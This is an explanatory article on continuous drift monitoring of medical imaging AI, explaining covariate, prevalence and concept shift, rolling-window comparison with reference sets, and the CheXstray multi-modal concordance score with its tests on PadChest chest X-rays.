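# Continuous monitoring of medical imaging AI with rolling windows and reference sets

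## What changes after deployment, and how a rolling window detects it

Continuous monitoring of medical imaging AI means checking, for as long as a hospital uses a model, whether it still reads scans as well as it did in testing. These models take an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan or a mammogram and return a score for some finding, such as bleeding in the brain or a collapsed lung. Hospitals use the score to move urgent scans up the radiologist's list, or show it beside the image as a second opinion. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, count 1,016 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of December 2024, of which 777 were for radiology. A year later the total was 1,357, and Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of them had studies of outcomes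 such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Testing before sale mostly means running the model on old scans. According to FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), such tests may give a baseline but were not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing hospital.

Most of these models are locked, so their internal numbers stay fixed after approval and the same image always produces the same score. When accuracy falls, the cause is therefore usually outside the model. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, tells users to expect a decline because hospitals change their equipment and scanning protocols, software updates alter the noise in the images, and the patient population changes. Vendor updates are the exception because they can change the model itself. The statement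 cites a breast screening product whose new version recalled a substantially different share of women for further tests, so the threshold had to change before the clinic could keep using it.

A kidney imaging model's performance dropped quickly and steeply when its developers ran it in a silent trial, meaning on new patients but without letting the results affect care. *The silent trial* lists the possible causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61 in the training data), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%), and the images looked different even after the same cropping and normalisation. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs improved AUROC slightly and the other measures not at all, so age and side were probably not the main cause.

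The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the most common measure of accuracy in this field. It is the probability that the model scores a random scan with the finding above a random scan without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks scans, so a model can keep its AUROC and still become much less useful.

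### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how those data relate to the ground truth. The ground truth is the correct answer for a scan, usually taken from a radiologist's report or review. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls the input X and the ground truth Y, and classifies drift by which probability distribution changes.

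**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital replaces an old X-ray machine, and the new images are sharper and have a different contrast. A radiologist would reach the same diagnosis from either machine's image of a patient, but the model may not, because its training data included few images like the new ones.

**Prevalence shift**, or label shift, is a change in how common a disease is, P(Y), while how scans of sick and healthy patients look, P(X | Y), stays the same. A winter outbreak of pneumonia is a clear example. Suppose a model flags 90% of chest X-rays with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, then in 1,000 scans the model flags 18 of the 20 true cases and 98 healthy patients, so about one flag in six is right. If the outbreak raises the rate to 10%, the model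 flags 90 true cases and 90 healthy patients, so half the flags are right. It also misses ten cases per thousand scans instead of two. The AUROC stays the same. When the outbreak ends, radiologists who had got used to half the flags being right are back to one in six.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of a label Y given an image X. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines that assign a different label to the same patient. In radiology, a department might raise the size at which a lung nodule needs follow-up from 4 to 6 millimetres. A 5-millimetre nodule that used to be a positive finding would then be negative on the same image, but a locked model would keep flagging it.

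Real events usually cause more than one kind of shift. If a hospital extends a collapsed-lung model from its wards to its outpatient clinic, collapsed lungs become rarer (prevalence shift), and the images change too (covariate shift), because an X-ray of a patient lying in bed looks different from one of a patient standing up. Knowing that something has changed is not enough to choose a remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a correction meant for prevalence shift can badly damage a model's results when the real cause is covariate shift.

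### Why hospitals cannot simply measure accuracy every day

The obvious way to catch all three kinds of drift is direct performance monitoring, which compares the model's answers with the ground truth and raises an alarm when accuracy drops. For a measure m such as AUROC, the alarm goes off when m(recent scans) < m(validation scans) − margin. The validation scans come from the original test, and the hospital picks the margin beforehand.

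The difficulty is getting the ground truth. For some tools it takes years, because a score for the risk of future cancer can be checked only after enough time has passed to see whether the patient develops it. For others it never arrives, and Brady and colleagues give the example of software that takes measurements, such as organ volume, that people cannot easily repeat by hand at scale. Where a radiologist could supply the answer, the work is expensive, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes the time and expertise needed for manual review as prohibitive.

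If a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and 2% of them show the finding, it has about four positive scans a day. If the model misses one, its measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) is 75%, but four scans are too few to judge the model. Over 30 days there are about 120 positive scans. Even with that many, if the true sensitivity is 90%, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. Finding those 120 requires someone to review 6,000 scans, which at one minute each takes 100 hours a month for one model.

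The common shortcut is to treat the radiologist's final report as the ground truth. It works best for triage tools, which look for findings that radiologists report anyway. Software can read the reports, and the 2025 study above used a group of language models to do so for a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain. But reports can be ambiguous, and one radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues objected that a second unproven tool leaves the hospital with "two variables". Radiologists have also often seen the model's answer before writing the report, and people tend to lean towards what an automated system tells them (automation bias), so the report may agree with the model partly because the model influenced it.

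Asking radiologists to click "agree" or "disagree" on each result does not solve this problem. Several of the people Chow and colleagues interviewed said that users click inconsistently, and one added that they tend to click on errors and skip normal cases.

Most monitoring systems therefore avoid the work of establishing ground truth and use only the inputs and the model's outputs, which the hospital already has on the day of the scan. This label-free monitoring compares recent scans or scores with those from a period when the model worked. Guan and colleagues list output signals such as the frequency of each prediction and the model's average confidence. If a model used to flag 8% of head scans and now flags 15%, something has changed, but staff can't tell from the rate alone whether the cause is a rise in strokes or a badly adjusted scanner.

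Label-free monitoring cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) alone. In that case, the scans X keep the same distribution, and because the model f is fixed, so do its scores f(X). Every input and output signal stays flat while accuracy falls, so the department with the new nodule rule would get no alarm. Label-free monitoring can also raise a false alarm, because a new scanner can change every image a little without causing the model to make more mistakes.

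A middle option is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that does this, and reports that it estimates classification accuracy with 36.4% less error than existing methods. MOVAL is mainly meant to handle changes in how hospitals acquire images. It relies on a model's confidence being a decent guide to its correctness, and concept shift breaks that link. The paper presents MOVAL as a way to inform safe deployment, not guarantee it.

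### A drifting stream and a single odd scan

Monitoring for drift differs from catching one bad input. If someone mistakenly sends a knee X-ray to a chest model, the model may return a confident but meaningless score. Guan and colleagues call such an input, far outside anything in the training data, a data anomaly. However, one knee X-ray among a month's 6,000 scans does not visibly change any average.

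A collection of scans can also drift when no individual scan is odd. If the typical patient's age rises gradually from 55 to 62, a filter that checks scans one at a time will pass them all. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme with separate projects for odd scans and for drift. A hospital needs both kinds of check, and a rolling window detects only drift.

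### The rolling window, step by step

Most label-free systems follow the same procedure.

1. Collect a reference set, a fixed collection of past scans on which the hospital knows the model's accuracy. How many scans it needs is a statistical question in its own right.
2. Gather a detection window: all scans from the most recent stretch of time, say 30 days.
3. Compare the window with the reference set, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit chosen in advance.
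4. Move the window forward by one stride, often a single day, so that the newest scans come in and the oldest drop out.
5. Repeat for as long as the model is in use.

The comparison needs numbers or categories, which come from three sources. The first is DICOM metadata, the fields stored with each image in the standard medical imaging file format, such as scanner model, view position and patient sex. These fields are easy to read, although Brady and colleagues caution that they are sometimes incomplete. The second is an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network produces to summarise an image's appearance. Images that look alike get similar lists. The third is the model's own scores. CheXstray, an early monitoring system for chest X-rays, merges all three into one number.

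The reference set stays fixed so that monitoring can detect slow changes. If a system compared each month only with the month before, and image quality fell by 1% a month, no single comparison would look alarming, but after two years the images would be more than 20% worse. Against a fixed reference, the gap keeps growing until it crosses the limit.

The procedure is short in symbols. Let xᵢ be scan number i and tᵢ the time when the hospital took it. Let τ be the length of the window and δ the stride. The window that ends at time t_k is

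W_k = {xᵢ : t_k − τ < tᵢ ≤ t_k}, with t_{k+1} = t_k + δ.

W_k holds every scan from the last τ days, and the next window ends δ days later. If τ = 30 days, δ = 1 day and t_k is midnight at the end of 30 June, the window covers 1 to 30 June. The next covers 2 June to 1 July, so the two share 29 of their 30 days. Alarms on two successive days therefore rest on nearly the same scans, and the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

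Suppose the hospital switches all its chest X-rays to a new machine on the morning of 1 July and takes the same number of scans every day.

| Window ends | Scans in the window | Days from the new machine | Share of the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June | 1 June to 30 June | 0 | 0% |
| 1 July | 2 June to 1 July | 1 | 3% |
| 10 July | 11 June to 10 July | 10 | 33% |
| 15 July | 16 June to 15 July | 15 | 50% |
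| 30 July | 1 July to 30 July | 30 | 100% |

If a new machine replaces the old one on 1 July, a 30-day rolling window contains only the new machine's images from 30 July. After d days, the new machine's share of the window is d/30, up to a maximum of one. The date of the alarm depends on the limit. Suppose the monitor tracks average image brightness, which was 100 on the old machine and is 112 on the new one. The window's average rises by 0.4 a day, so a limit of 106 triggers an alarm on 15 July. A limit of 103 triggers one on 8 July, but it also causes more false alarms in ordinary months.

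A shorter window reacts sooner. A seven-day average would pass 106 on 4 July. But at 200 scans a day it would cover 1,400 scans instead of 6,000, so it would vary about twice as much by chance. The stride sets how often someone gets a result, not how fast the window fills. With a weekly stride, the 15 July alarm could come as late as 21 July.

If the new machine takes only a quarter of the hospital's X-rays, the average settles at 103 and never crosses the limit of 106, however badly the model does on that quarter. Brady and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a model for brain bleeding gets worse on one CT scanner after a software upgrade, and the hospital finds the cause only by looking at each scanner separately. Direct performance monitoring can use the same window but has to wait for labels. If ground truth takes two weeks to arrive, the window of labelled scans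 is half full of the new machine's images on 29 July, two weeks after the label-free window.

### Who monitors now

Brady and colleagues call for re-evaluating every model at least once a year, and more often where a known cause of drift has appeared. They consider continuous monitoring better still, but too expensive for most institutions to build themselves. Current practice falls well short of this. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the US between April and June 2024, and ten were not monitoring, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. The usual method was to compare the model's results with the reports by hand, though one interviewee used language software for this, and the most common complaint was a lack of time and resources. The researchers had picked people with experience or an interest in AI, so radiology departments at large probably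 do less. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that community hospitals largely lack practical tools for checking a model after deployment. Some of this may change in the US. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said on 18 November 2026 that the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data from use in hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, and that recruitment of hospitals will run until March 2027.

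## CheXstray: combining metadata, image and model-output signals in one score

Step 3 of the rolling-window procedure, the comparison with the reference set, can be done in many ways. A chest X-ray comes with dozens of recorded fields, and a neural network can add hundreds of numbers describing its appearance. CheXstray combines all of these into one score for each detection window. Researchers at Microsoft and Stanford released it as a preprint in 2022 and presented it in 2023 at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing.

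Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) argue in the preprint *CheXstray* that a hospital cannot sensibly act on each monitored number separately, because a few of the changes are critical and many are irrelevant. Their set-up tracks roughly 150 numbers. If each had its own alarm with a 1% chance of going off wrongly on any day, staff would get one or two false alarms a day on average. They therefore combine the numbers into one score, multi-modal concordance (MMC), which measures agreement with the reference set. The score stays steady in ordinary months and falls when the data drift.

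The researchers monitored a neural network that scores frontal chest X-rays for ten labels: nine findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and "no finding". The reference set was 15,267 images from the public PadChest collection, taken at San Juan Hospital in Spain during 2013. These images had labels, so the researchers knew how accurate the model was on them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.776 for lesions to 0.966 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

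### DICOM fields

CheXstray reads 13 fields from each image's metadata. Two describe the patient (age and sex). Six describe how the hospital took the image (view position, device manufacturer, whether the view is frontal, tube current, exposure and relative exposure). The other five describe how the file stores the image, including bits per pixel and spatial resolution.

These fields identify the cause of a change. If a routing error starts sending side views to a model built for frontal ones, the view-position field changes immediately, and anyone looking at it can tell what went wrong. The other two signals would probably change too, but they wouldn't show why.

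Many changes do not appear in the metadata, though. A software update might sharpen every image without changing the recorded manufacturer, exposure or view position. Soin and colleagues point out that such a change can affect the model even if a person cannot see it.

The metadata fields are also unreliable. *Monitoring AI solutions in healthcare* (Lungren, Tarapov and colleagues, 2022), a company blog post by four of CheXstray's developers, describes DICOM metadata as inconsistent between scanner models, manufacturers and even firmware versions. An update that only changed the spelling of the manufacturer's name would therefore look like a new scanner. Some hospitals also remove fields to protect patients' privacy, which leaves little or no metadata for a monitor that receives the scans afterwards.

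### The latent vector of a variational autoencoder

CheXstray uses an embedding to track the images. Comparing pixels directly would not work well, because thousands of pixels change when a patient stands two centimetres to the left, even though nothing of medical interest does.

The embedding comes from an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list alone. Training adjusts both halves so that the rebuilt images resemble the originals. In CheXstray, the input is a greyscale image of 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 values) and the latent vector has only 128 numbers, so the encoder keeps only the information that helps most in rebuilding the image.

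A plain autoencoder has a weakness for this purpose. It can give two similar images very different lists, as long as the decoder can still turn each list back into the right picture. A variational autoencoder (VAE) largely prevents this. For each of the 128 numbers, its encoder produces a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, instead of one fixed value. The decoder then has to rebuild the image from a random draw from those curves. Because any nearby draw must also give roughly the right picture, neighbouring lists come to stand for similar images. In its standard form, training minimises

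loss(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ).

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and q(z | x) is the set of bell curves that the encoder produces for x. The first term measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises curves that are far from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, which keeps the lists for different images close together on a common scale.

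Soin and colleagues trained their VAE from scratch on frontal and side views from the older PadChest images. Monitoring requires only the encoder. They tracked the full latent vector rather than the VAE's reconstruction error, which would be simpler, because a single error value per image gives little information about how the image has changed.

Their appendix gives some evidence that the latent vector holds useful information. It compares the average vectors of different groups of images. Patients aged 12 and under had a clearly different average from older patients, and images from a separate paediatric collection resembled those of the younger group from Spain. Several of the vector's 128 numbers had opposite signs for frontal and side views. Images from the two main types of X-ray detector also differed, though less. The VAE received only pixels, not age or view, so this information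 must have come from the images.

Only the latent vector can reveal a change in appearance before it affects the model's scores when no metadata field records it. However, the monitored model takes images of 320 × 320 pixels, more than six times as many pixels as the VAE takes, so a change in fine texture might affect the model but barely register in the vector. The vector's 128 numbers also have no predefined meanings, so when one shifts, someone still has to look at the scans to find out why.

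### The model's raw scores

The third signal is the model's ten outputs for each image, all between 0 and 1. CheXstray uses these raw scores instead of the yes-or-no answers that a hospital gets by applying a threshold. If the threshold for pneumonia is 0.5 and the typical score on a healthy patient rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over a few months, the number of flags might hardly change, but the distribution of raw scores would shift a lot.

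The model's output scores are the only signal that depends on the model, so they help distinguish changes that affect it from changes that do not. They also respond to prevalence shift, which may leave patients' ages and scanner settings largely unchanged. However, a shift in the scores, like a change in the flag rate, does not show what caused it.

Concept shift remains invisible to all three signals, and Soin and colleagues state that they assume the link between image and label is fixed.

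### Measuring how far one signal has moved

CheXstray compares each signal's distribution in the detection window with its distribution in the reference set. It uses one statistic for continuous values such as age, latent numbers and scores, and another for categories such as sex or manufacturer.

For continuous values it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) statistic. Let F_R(x) be the share of reference scans with a value of x or less, and F_ω(x) the same share for the detection window ω. Then

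D = max over x of |F_R(x) − F_ω(x)|.

If 40% of reference patients and 30% of recent patients are 55 or younger, and the gap is smaller at every other age cutoff, then D = 0.10. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

For categories it uses the chi-squared statistic. Let O_k be the number of window scans in category k, and E_k the number to expect if the window had the same proportions as the reference set. Then

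χ² = Σ_k (O_k − E_k)² / E_k.

In an invented example, 2,500 scans are split among three view positions with reference shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the expected counts are 1,500, 750 and 250. If the actual counts are 1,400, 800 and 300, then χ² = 6.7 + 3.3 + 10 = 20. The smallest category contributes most because 50 extra scans are a larger deviation relative to an expected 250 than to an expected 750.

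Both statistics come from standard significance tests, which also produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets really came from the same distribution. Soin and colleagues tried p-values and dropped them because they were noisy and gave an inconsistent measure of similarity. A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of scans, while monitoring mainly requires the size of the difference. For example, with 150 recent scans, a K–S statistic of 0.05 against the 15,267 reference images gives a p-value of about 0.85, which looks like no drift. With 2,500 scans, the same statistic gives about 0.00004, which looks like overwhelming evidence of drift. Very small p-values are also hard to compare, since 0.00004 and 0.0000004 both mean only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

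The statistics have weaknesses too, and *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) lists several. The paper describes MMC+, CheXstray's successor, which some of the same people developed. The chi-squared formula divides by the expected count, so it is undefined when a category appears in the window but never in the reference set. This happens when a hospital buys a new model of scanner, and someone then has to patch the formula.

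The K–S statistic, D, measures how many scans' values have shifted, but not how far. If every scan had a tube current of 200 units, D would reach its maximum of 1 whether the current then rose to 201 or to 400 on all of them.

CheXstray also has to compare each of the 128 latent numbers and each of the ten scores separately, because the K–S statistic works on one number at a time. The statistic can therefore miss a change in how two quantities are related. For example, a hospital with equal numbers of older and younger patients might X-ray the older ones lying down and the younger ones standing up, and then reverse this. The distributions of age and position would each stay the same, so both statistics would stay near zero.

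### Drawing 2,500 scans, 20 times

The χ² statistic also depends on the number of scans. In the invented view-position example, 250 scans in the same proportions would have given a χ² of 2 instead of 20. A busy month would therefore appear to drift more than a quiet one even if both had the same mix of patients.

CheXstray handles this by computing every statistic on the same number of scans. From the detection window it draws K = 2,500 scans at random, with replacement, so the same scan can come up several times. It computes the statistic, repeats the whole draw N = 20 times, and averages the results:

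ψ̂_i(ω) = (1/N) Σ_{n=1..N} ψ_i(θ^K_n(ω)).

In this formula, ψ_i is the statistic for signal i, either K–S or chi-squared, and θ^K_n(ω) is the nth random draw of K scans from the window. The hat on ψ̂ marks the average.

This puts every window on the same scale but adds no information. PadChest's test year, 2014, has 11,509 images, or about 950 in a typical 30-day window. A draw of 2,500 from those 950 images picks each one 2.6 times on average and misses about 7% of them. The result still depends on at most 950 patients, and if they happened to be older than usual, all 20 draws will contain too many old patients.

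Resampling a small window raises the chi-squared statistic even when there is no drift. For a signal with c categories, the statistic's average value after resampling is roughly (c − 1)(1 + K/n), where n is the number of scans actually in the window. With three view positions, the average is about 2 for 2,500 fresh scans with no resampling, about 7 for a resampled window of 950, and about 35 for a resampled window of 150. That last value is well above the 20 that a real change in view positions produced in the example above. Averaging over 20 draws makes the result steadier but doesn't lower it. A quiet holiday month could therefore look like drift, partly because of the resampling that was meant to remove the effect of window size.

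Soin and colleagues skip any window with fewer than 150 exams, which removes the worst cases. Merkow and colleagues later objected that resampling to a fixed size discards information about how uncertain a small window is. MMC+ instead reports a range around its score.

### From many statistics to one score

CheXstray expresses each statistic relative to its own normal fluctuation before combining them. D never exceeds 1, while χ² has no upper limit, so a moderate χ² of 20 would outweigh even the largest possible D in a raw sum.

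To find the normal values of each signal, the researchers slid a 30-day window through the 2013 reference data one day at a time and computed every statistic at each position. For signal i, these values have mean ζ_i and standard deviation η_i. The standardised value for a new window is (ψ̂_i(ω) − ζ_i) / η_i, the number of standard deviations by which the signal exceeds its usual distance from the reference set. In another invented example, χ² for view position normally averages 7 with a standard deviation of 5, and D for age averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A χ² of 20 is then 2.6 standard deviations above normal, while a D of 0.10 is 7 above and so much more unusual, despite being the smaller raw number.

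A year of data gives more than 300 window positions, but neighbouring windows share nearly all their scans, so η_i is based on only about twelve separate months. Lungren and colleagues also describe comparing each window with the whole reference set, including the window's own scans. One month makes up about 8% of the year, so the measured differences are about 8% smaller than they would be against the other eleven months. This makes a new month look slightly more unusual than it is.

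The final step is a weighted sum over all L signals:

MMC(ω) = Σ_{i=1..L} (α_i / η_i) (ψ̂_i(ω) − ζ_i).

The weight α_i reflects how closely signal i has followed the model's accuracy in the past. Both statistics grow as the window becomes less like the reference set, so a plain weighted sum would rise with drift. Because MMC is supposed to measure agreement, the developers flip the sign of each weight, so drift makes the score fall below zero.

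Here is an invented example with only three signals.

| Signal | Standard deviations above normal | Weight before the sign flip | Contribution to MMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient sex | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One latent number | 4 | 0.7 | −2.8 |
| Pneumonia score | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −4.0 |

Soin and colleagues also compute an unweighted baseline, MMC₀, which is the average of the three deviations with the sign flipped. Here it would be −2.3, compared with −4.0 for the weighted MMC. Part of the gap is due to scale, because the MMC weights need not add up to one. Dividing −4.0 by the total weight of 1.4 gives −2.9. The rest of the gap arises because the latent number has the largest weight and also moved furthest.

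An MMC of −4 at one hospital is not equivalent to −4 at another, because the score depends on the number of signals and the size of their weights. Soin and colleagues plot the score over time but set no alarm threshold. A hospital could choose one by computing MMC for its own reference windows and seeing how low the score falls in normal months.

Combining signals into one score can also hide drift. In a plain average of 150 signals, a shift of ten standard deviations in a single field lowers the score by less than 0.1. Any signal that is closer to the reference than usual has a negative standardised value, which cancels some of the drift in other signals. The individual terms are still available to explain a drop, but a hospital that watches only the total will not look at them until the score has already fallen.

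### Where the weights come from

Equal weights would give a change in bits per pixel as much say as a change in the appearance of the lungs. Soin and colleagues mention that clinicians could set the weights by hand, but with about 150 signals this would be slow. Their automatic method uses the reference period, when the ground truth is available, to check which signals moved when accuracy moved:

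α_i = |corr(ψ̂_i(Ω_α), ρ(Ω_α))|.

Ω_α is a collection of detection windows, and ρ(Ω_α) is the model's AUROC in each of them. The correlation is the Pearson coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. An invented example with four windows illustrates the calculation.

| Window | AUROC | K–S statistic, one latent number | Chi-squared, patient sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.92 | 0.03 | 3 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5 |
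| C | 0.86 | 0.04 | 2 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.08 | 4 |

The latent number tends to move away from the reference as AUROC falls. Its correlation with AUROC is −0.87, so its weight is 0.87. The chi-squared value for sex has a correlation of 0 with AUROC, so its weight is 0, and in this example no change in the proportion of women would affect MMC, however large.

The method needs windows in which the model did badly, but the reference period has hardly any because the researchers chose a time when the model worked well. If AUROC only varies between 0.91 and 0.92, any correlation with it is mostly chance. So they created bad windows by adding scans from the 2013 data that the model got wrong, which they call hard data mining. In their drift experiments, they picked scans with a finding that got a low score and scans without it that got a high one. Adding these scans lowers AUROC, and the signals that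 change at the same time get large weights.

The weighting makes MMC more than a general measure of change, but it is also the most questionable part of the method. The weights describe one kind of failure, an excess of difficult cases from the same hospital in the same year. A new scanner could harm the model in a different way. If the hard cases of 2013 came from the same machines as the easy ones, the manufacturer field would get a weight near zero, and a change in that field would barely affect MMC when the hospital replaced its machines. The latent numbers might still reflect the change, but only if they also differed between hard and easy cases.

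The researchers selected the hard cases by the model's scores, so adding those cases to a window necessarily changes its score distribution. Signals based on the scores will therefore tend to get large weights in the enriched windows, whether or not they would follow accuracy as closely in a real decline.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, it gives the same weight to a signal that drifts from the reference when AUROC rises as to one that drifts when AUROC falls. Both kinds of drift lower MMC, so a fall in the score might accompany an improvement in accuracy. This is a further problem for anyone who uses MMC as a stand-in for accuracy, though it may not matter to someone who uses it to measure change.

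Each signal also has only one weight, although the model detects nine findings. If a change in view position makes the model worse only at detecting enlarged hearts, a weight based on overall accuracy will understate how much the change matters for that finding.

CheXstray avoids daily labeling of new scans, but it needs labels for the reference set, both to establish that the model was accurate and to compute the AUROC in each window. PadChest came with labels, some from radiologists and the rest from software that read the reports. A hospital without labels would need about 254 hours to review a reference set of the same size, 15,267 images, at a minute per image. The unweighted MMC₀ needs no labels to set weights, but it still needs a reference set on which the model is known to work, because similarity to a period of poor accuracy would not show that the model is accurate now.

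If the vendor updates the model, the old labels remain valid but the scores change, so the hospital has to run the new version on the reference scans and recompute the AUROC, the weights and the normal ranges of the score signals.

### The conference paper and the code

The MICCAI version, *CheXstray* (Merkow and colleagues, 2023), has a new title and first author but uses the same datasets and the same three inputs (DICOM metadata, a VAE's representation of the image, and the model's output probabilities). It also keeps the central claim that the score is a strong proxy for performance measured against ground truth. The method seems to have changed little. When Merkow and colleagues described their earlier conference work in 2024, they listed the chi-squared and K–S tests, the resampling to a fixed size and the 128-number VAE as the parts they were replacing.

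Microsoft's public *MedImaging ModelDriftMonitoring* code includes notebooks for computing MMC from precomputed statistics or training new models from scratch. Users can supply their own chest X-rays and must choose a reference set. Without metadata or ground truth, the analysis uses only the VAE and the model's scores. Microsoft restricts the code to research and development and states that its performance in clinical use has not been established.

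## CheXstray tested on simulated drift in Spanish chest X-rays

In 2022 Soin and colleagues tested MMC by replaying a year of chest X-rays as if they were arriving at a hospital day by day, with simulated drift added from a chosen date onwards. They had labels for every scan, so they could compute the model's AUROC in each detection window and check whether MMC, which uses no labels from the new scans, fell when AUROC did.

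### The PadChest stream

Soin and colleagues chose PadChest because it keeps the real date of each exam, which many public collections remove to protect patients. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) write in *PadChest* that the collection has more than 160,000 images from 67,000 patients, and that 18 radiologists at San Juan Hospital in Alicante reported on them between 2009 and 2017. Soin and colleagues split the images by date, using the 63,699 images up to the end of 2012 for training, the 15,267 from 2013 as the reference set, and the 11,509 from 2014 as simulated new scans. They left out the later years because, in their view, most AI models have a life cycle of about a year.

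The monitored model was DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network. The researchers started from a version trained on ordinary photographs and trained it on about 191,000 frontal X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They then retrained only its final layer on the Spanish images, much as a hospital might adapt a model built elsewhere. After that, they kept the network fixed while running all of PadChest through it in date order.

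The windows were again 30 days long, with a one-day stride. Windows with fewer than 150 exams were skipped. That happens only when volume falls to about a sixth of normal, but PadChest has periods when the daily number of exams drops sharply.

For two of the three tests, the accuracy measure is a micro-averaged AUROC. It ranks all the scores, ten per image with one for each label, in a single list, so common findings have the most influence on the result. In 2014 there were 2,018 images with a lung opacity (a cloudy area) and 17 with oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), so the model could stop recognising oedema altogether and the AUROC would hardly change.

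Without simulated drift, the 2014 stream looks much like the 2013 reference year. The share of images with no finding was 30.4% in 2013 and 30.6% in 2014, while enlarged hearts fell from 8.9% to 8.1% and pneumonia from 3.8% to 3.3%. Soin and colleagues saw no visible drop in this stream, which is mild evidence that MMC stays stable when the data change little.

The source of the ground-truth labels did change in 2014. Bustos and colleagues had doctors label 27% of the reports by hand, all of them from 2014 to 2017, and trained a neural network on those to label the rest. The reference year therefore has only machine-generated labels, while the 2014 stream has a mixture. The network's labels were good, with an F1 score of 0.93 (1.0 means no missed and no false labels). Still, any difference between the two labeling methods would change the measured AUROC even if the images and the model stayed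 the same, and MMC cannot respond to that.

### Replacing the daily scans with hard ones

In the main test, the stream ran unchanged until 1 June 2014. From then on, the researchers replaced every exam with one drawn at random from a pool of exams that were hard for the model, keeping the number of exams per day the same. A setting called Q controlled how hard the pool was. With Q = 0.25, the pool contained, for each label, the highest-scoring quarter of scans without the finding and the lowest-scoring quarter of scans with it. With Q = 1, it contained all the exams.

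An invented example shows how much this selection lowers AUROC. Suppose four healthy patients have pneumonia scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four patients with pneumonia have scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. Q = 0.5 keeps the healthy scores 0.3 and 0.6 and the pneumonia scores 0.4 and 0.7, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Q = 0.25 keeps only the healthy score 0.6 and the pneumonia score 0.4, so the AUROC is 0. The real pool mixed scans picked for ten labels, and a scan that is hard for pneumonia may be easy for the other nine, so the averaged AUROC should fall less than this.

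AUROC and MMC both fell further as the researchers lowered Q. MMC, the weighted score, clearly separated the three simulated streams, in the same order as their accuracy. The unweighted version, MMC₀, also responded, but its three curves lay close together. Soin and colleagues take this difference to show the value of the weights.

But much of that agreement came from the test's design, because the researchers had fitted the weights on windows enriched with hard scans from 2013 and then simulated drift with hard scans chosen in the same way. Even if the pool contained only 2014 scans, which had not been used to fit the weights, the test could only show that MMC detects the kind of failure it had been tuned to detect.

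The selection also directly shifts the distribution of the model's scores by a large amount. For example, 379 images from 2014 showed pneumonia and 11,130 did not, so at Q = 0.25 a pool for pneumonia alone would hold about 95 images with it and 2,783 without. Nearly all of these images would have pneumonia scores normally found only in the top quarter or so. The K–S statistic for that score would be about 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, even if the patients and scanners were no different. A real decline could shift the scores much less. If a new scanner blurred small lesions, the model might miss more of them while its scores as a whole barely changed, because only 294 images in 2014 showed a lesion.

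Some of the hard scans were probably mislabeled. If the software misread a healthy patient's report as pneumonia, the model will give the scan a low pneumonia score, and the selection rule will treat that correct answer as an error. If 5% of the 379 pneumonia labels were wrong and all 19 of those scans scored low, they would make up a fifth of the 95 scans in the pool. Part of the fall in AUROC would then come from bad labels and not from the model.

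### Side views that slip through

In the second test, the researchers simulated a failure of the metadata filter that hospital software uses to decide which scans go to which AI model. Lungren and colleagues point out that a clinician who receives the wrong kind of scan will usually tell the IT department, whereas an automated model can keep processing such scans unnoticed. The network had been trained only on frontal views. On one date, side views began to enter the stream alongside the frontal ones, and from a later date the stream contained only side views.

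AUROC dropped from above 0.9 to around 0.85 when the side views were added, and to about 0.75 when only side views remained. MMC dropped to about −4 and then to about −8.

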